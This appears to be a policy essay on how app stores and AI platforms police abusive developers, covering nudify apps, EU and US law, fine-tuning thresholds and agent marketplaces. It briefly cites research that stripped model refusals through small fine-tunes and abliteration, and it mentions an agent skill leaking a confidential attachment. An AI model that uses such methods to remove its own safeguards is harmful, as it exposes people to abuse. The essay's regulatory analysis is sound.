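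Apple gave an earlier private warning to Uber. Under Apple's guidelines, developers who trick reviewers "will be expelled" from its developer programme. But when Apple discovered in 2015 that Uber had a way of identifying iPhones and was hiding it from Apple's staff, Tim Cook told Uber's chief executive to stop or lose the app. Uber stopped and stayed in the store. Apple does sometimes punish large companies. In 2019 it disabled Facebook's internal apps for about a day because Facebook had used its licence for such apps to collect data from the public.

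Smaller developers also got chances to fix their apps in 2026. A Polish company released a corrected Android version of its dress-up app shortly after the watchdog contacted it, and several other developers tightened their filters. But some seem to have received much less explanation than a company such as xAI could expect. Tsai (2026), in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, quotes Phillip Shoemaker on the developer of an AI photo app whose account Apple had closed. The closure notice didn't identify an app, a version or a date. Shoemaker says a separate fraud team used to decide such cases, but that app reviewers have decided them since about mid-2026. Reviewers tired of a developer's repeated submissions may now also decide whether that developer is dishonest.

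This evidence suggests that app stores are more patient with large developers, but doesn't prove it, because much of the contact between stores and developers is private. Patience can also be justified, since removing X would cut many people off from news and conversation, while removing an obscure photo editor would affect few. A short public deadline would be fairer than indefinite patience. Apple could have required X to turn off image editing within 48 hours and removed the app if it refused.

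The Grok case also shows that policing a model provider's own app isn't enough. When the watchdog tested Grok's apps in April, they refused to undress women in images, but Uncensored AI — No Filter Chat, a small app that used xAI's technology, complied. Its developer said it hadn't known Grok could produce such images, and then tightened the moderation settings. Apple holds developers responsible for everything in their apps, including other companies' components. But xAI could have protected every customer's users at once by making the strict settings the default.

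### One gatekeeper or several

Apple argues that iPhones are safer if apps come only from its store. One company can then apply the same rules to every app, and a scammer can't persuade a user to install something from elsewhere. The judge in *Epic v. Apple* accepted that human review adds some protection.

Apple's critics reply that checking apps for security doesn't require controlling where people get them. On Macs, Apple scans software from outside its store and can block it if it turns out to be malicious. Apple could do the same on phones and let stores compete on prices, content rules and the quality of their review.

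The European Union has been testing this since March 2024. Its Digital Markets Act requires Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones, but lets it take necessary and proportionate steps to protect the device. Apple does this through notarization, which checks whether an app is free of known malware and works as described. Apps from other stores don't have to follow most of Apple's rules on content and business.

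In February 2025 the alternative store AltStore PAL used this freedom to offer Hot Tub, a pornography app that Apple had notarized. Apple said that such apps put users at risk, especially children, and that the law forced it to allow this one. To supporters of the law, it meant that adults could now choose a legal app that Apple disliked. The case shows that the two kinds of checks can be separated, but not whether separating them exposes users to more malware.

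The separation isn't complete, however. Rijo reports that Apple's October revision also bans apps from alternative distribution if they facilitate human trafficking or the exploitation of children, so notarization now covers some harms to people as well as threats to the phone. Few people would object to that ban, but undressing apps that target adults are a harder case. Apple can refuse to notarize them, which extends its content rules to every store, or it can leave each store to keep them out.

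In the April searches, 18 of 46 apps on Apple's store (39 percent) could undress women or show them scantily clad, compared with 20 of 49 on Google Play (41 percent). The shares were almost the same even though Android users can install apps from elsewhere and iPhone users in the United States ordinarily can't. These samples are small and leave out apps from outside the two stores, where Android users face more risk. But they suggest that a company doesn't police its app store better just because the store has no rivals.

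Letting in more stores won't necessarily improve matters either. On Android, Kotzias and colleagues found that Amazon's store had nearly as few unwanted apps as Google Play, but Huawei's had many more. It would make sense for Apple to publish the share of each store's notarized apps that later prove malicious. Users and regulators could then see which stores are careful, and whether Apple's warnings about the others are justified.

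### When governments use the gatekeeper

If everyone has to get apps from one store, a government that wants an app gone has to persuade only one company. The 2,045 apps that Apple removed on government demand in 2025 came from these countries and regions, according to Apple:

| Country or region | Apps removed | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,213 | 59% |
| Vietnam | 335 | 16% |
| Mainland China | 196 | 10% |
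| South Korea | 108 | 5% |
| India | 54 | 3% |
| United States | 39 | 2% |
| All others | 100 | 5% |

Some government demands may concern illegal gambling or fraud, while others help a government control what people read. In 2024, for example, Apple removed a number of VPN apps from its Russian store at the request of the country's communications regulator. People use these apps to reach blocked websites. An Android user in Russia can install a VPN app from a website instead, but an iPhone user ordinarily can't.

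China's total leaves out apps that Apple removed in earlier years and apps that developers never offered there because they expected a refusal, so a low count doesn't show that a government interferes less.

Removals made under informal pressure may not appear in the figures. Apple attributes all 39 removals in the United States to a law against apps from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and it restored those apps in February 2025. The count therefore excludes ICEBlock, which Apple removed in October 2025 after the attorney general demanded it. A better report would include every removal that followed a government request, whichever rule the company cited.

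Alternative stores reduce this danger only if the phone maker can't block their apps too. In 2025 Apple withdrew notarization from iTorrent, a file-sharing app on AltStore PAL, citing sanctions rules. Google's developer verification could give it a similar power over Android apps from outside Play. Governments could also order a model provider to cut off a news summary service or a human rights group's chatbot. Those groups would be safer running an open-weight model on their own computers, because the provider couldn't shut it off remotely.

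### What the law requires of stores

Laws can make enforcement worthwhile even when the harm doesn't drive customers away from a store. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms must let people report illegal content, and they must explain removals to the affected developers and handle their complaints. They must also suspend those who frequently provide clearly illegal content. Apple's App Store and Google Play each have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so they must also assess the risks their services create, reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit every year. The maximum fine is 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

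The risk assessment is especially useful against undressing apps. Under a rule about individual complaints, victims have to find each app, but a store that has to assess risks should examine its own search suggestions and advertisements before a watchdog does.

The United Kingdom's voluntary code for app stores and developers asks stores to remove an app within 48 hours of confirming that it is clearly malicious, review the developer's other apps and give developers clear reasons for rejections. It also asks them to check whether apps that haven't been updated for two years are still supported. The code mostly concerns security and privacy, so a store could follow it closely and still list an undressing app that never steals data. The 48 hours start only once the store has confirmed the problem, so a slow investigation doesn't count against the store.

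Several US states have passed laws that require stores to check users' ages:

| State | Main requirement | Status and start date |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | Verify age and get a parent's consent for minors' downloads | Passed in March 2025, with the main duties due to start in May 2026 |
| Texas | Similar to Utah | Due to start in January 2026, but a federal judge blocked it in December 2025 on free speech grounds |
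| Louisiana | Similar to Utah | Passed in 2025, with a start date of July 2026 |
| California | Ask for age when a device is set up and pass an age range to apps | Passed in 2025, with a start date of January 2027 |

Age checks alone wouldn't have solved the problem that the Tech Transparency Project found in October. Its test accounts already listed the user's age as 13. The stores still allowed the apps because their developers had described them as suitable for that age, and the stores relied on those descriptions. A parent asked to approve such an app would see the same misleading rating. Stores would have to test the ratings of popular apps, especially ones that edit photos of people.

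Other US laws deal with the images or their makers more than with stores. The federal Take It Down Act made it a crime to publish nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, and gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a process for removing them, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. The law helps victims whose images are already online, but it does less about an app whose users keep the images or send them privately. In November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, over sexualised images that Grok had made.

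Three U.S. senators have also questioned Apple and Google directly about their ability to identify repeat offenders, disrupt coordinated networks and monitor apps after approval (Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps*, 2026). These are better questions than how many apps the companies have removed.

### Who is responsible for a modified model

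The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to document how they trained each model, give developers who build on it the information they need, and have a policy for respecting copyright. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Some of the documentation duties don't apply to open models below that level.

A tutoring firm that uses such a model through an API doesn't become the model's provider, but it may have other duties, depending on what its product does. A system that grades exams, for instance, faces stricter rules than one that suggests reading.

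It is harder to decide what should happen when the firm fine-tunes the model. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested a test based on compute, the amount of calculation used in training. A company that modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original model was not among the most capable, the company's duties cover only what it changed, such as the new training data.

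This spares nearly all small developers. Suppose the original developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens. The tutoring firm would have to train the whole model on another 5 trillion to reach the threshold. If it used 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, it would train on 3 million tokens, less than a millionth of the threshold.

But compute is a poor measure of danger. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o hostile with 6,000 examples, and Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten. Abliteration needs hardly any training. A developer can therefore make a model much more dangerous while staying far below the threshold. The test is a bad way to decide whose model needs a safety check, though it is reasonable for deciding who should write technical documentation.

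Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, compare three ways to deal with these modifications. Governments could regulate the people who make them, which addresses the risk directly, but these developers are so numerous and varied that enforcement would be difficult and could discourage useful work. Governments could require the original developer to limit dangerous modifications, for example by restricting how customers can fine-tune a model. Or they could rely on gentler measures, such as voluntary guidance and clearer rules on who pays for damage.

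They expect that duties on original developers will be necessary, and that direct rules for downstream developers may also be justified where those developers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This fits the difference in control between APIs and open weights, because once a developer has published its weights, any later duty has to fall on whoever modifies, hosts or sells the model. Rules based on what a model can do, or on the use its developer offers it for, would cover a deepfake model that falls below a compute threshold.

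### Minimum duties for agent marketplaces

Bouzoukas would regulate the marketplaces that distribute agent extensions, such as plugins and skills, rather than the models. To investigate how the finance team's agent leaked a confidential attachment, someone would need to know what ran, what access it had, what it changed and when it stopped. Bouzoukas thinks a marketplace isn't ready to distribute extensions widely if its own records don't contain this information.

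Bouzoukas proposes six duties. How easily a marketplace can meet them depends on how much of the system it controls:

| Duty | A company's directory for its own agent | A registry that links to skills elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Verify publishers and track versions | Can do both, but may miss changes on a developer's server | Would have to verify authors and record a hash of each version |
| Disclose access in plain language and grant only what is needed | Can require this before listing | Can require disclosure, but needs the agent's software to limit access |
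| Restrict risky actions by default | Can build limits into the agent | Depends on the agent's maker |
| Give users a readable activity history | Can record every call to a plugin | Has no record of what happens on the user's computer |
| Disable an extension so that it stops running | Can disconnect it for everyone | Can only delist it |
| Remove abusive extensions by a set deadline and notify users | Knows which accounts connected it | May not know who downloaded it |

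Bouzoukas believes smaller marketplaces can meet these duties. That is plausible for verifying publishers and publishing deadlines, but a small registry can't build a working off switch alone. Part of that duty should fall on the company that makes the agent, since its software loads the skill and can refuse to run it.

Marketplaces would also publish the percentage of extensions with a verified publisher and clear disclosures, and the typical time needed to disable and remove a malicious extension. Both measures could mislead. If 99 percent of extensions had verified publishers, the other 1 percent could still contain most of the malware, and the typical response time could be two hours even if a few cases took months. Bouzoukas therefore wants independent reviewers to check a sample of cases against the marketplace's records. Publishing the slowest cases and measuring response time from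 the first complaint would also help.

The records also need protection, because a full history of what an invoice agent read and sent would be valuable to a thief. For most investigations, it could be enough for the marketplace to record which extension acted, when, on which file and for which recipient, without keeping the file's contents.

Governments could encourage this without passing a new law. A city that buys an agent for its benefits office could require the supplier to use only marketplaces that keep such records. Regulators of banks or hospitals could set the same requirement. Bouzoukas acknowledges that large companies could use such standards to keep out smaller rivals, particularly if a private certificate became the only way to prove compliance.

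### When developers can go elsewhere

A developer banned from Apple's store loses access to nearly all iPhone users, except in regions that allow other stores. But a developer banned by a model provider can often switch to another model by changing a few lines of code, and an author whose skill is rejected by a plugin directory can put it on a community registry the same day.

Suppose each platform independently turns away an abusive developer 90 percent of the time. If the developer tries two platforms, it has a 19 percent chance of getting onto at least one. If it tries 20, the chance is 88 percent. The careful platforms then pay for checks while the developer's fees go to a careless one. Some careful platforms may decide that strict rules only lose them business.

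Easy switching also has benefits. It lets the tutoring firm survive a mistaken suspension, and a provider that treats developers badly will lose them. A single gatekeeper for all AI models would be better placed to stop abuse, but a government could use it to silence critics, and the gatekeeper could use its power against competitors.

Enforcement is likely to work best where switching is hardest. A deepfake app that changes models still needs a way to take payments, and it needs Apple's or Google's store to reach most phone users. A popular agent can refuse to load a malicious skill even if a dozen registries list it. Where switching is easier, common legal duties would help, because a marketplace that checked its publishers would no longer lose business to rivals that were allowed to skip the checks.
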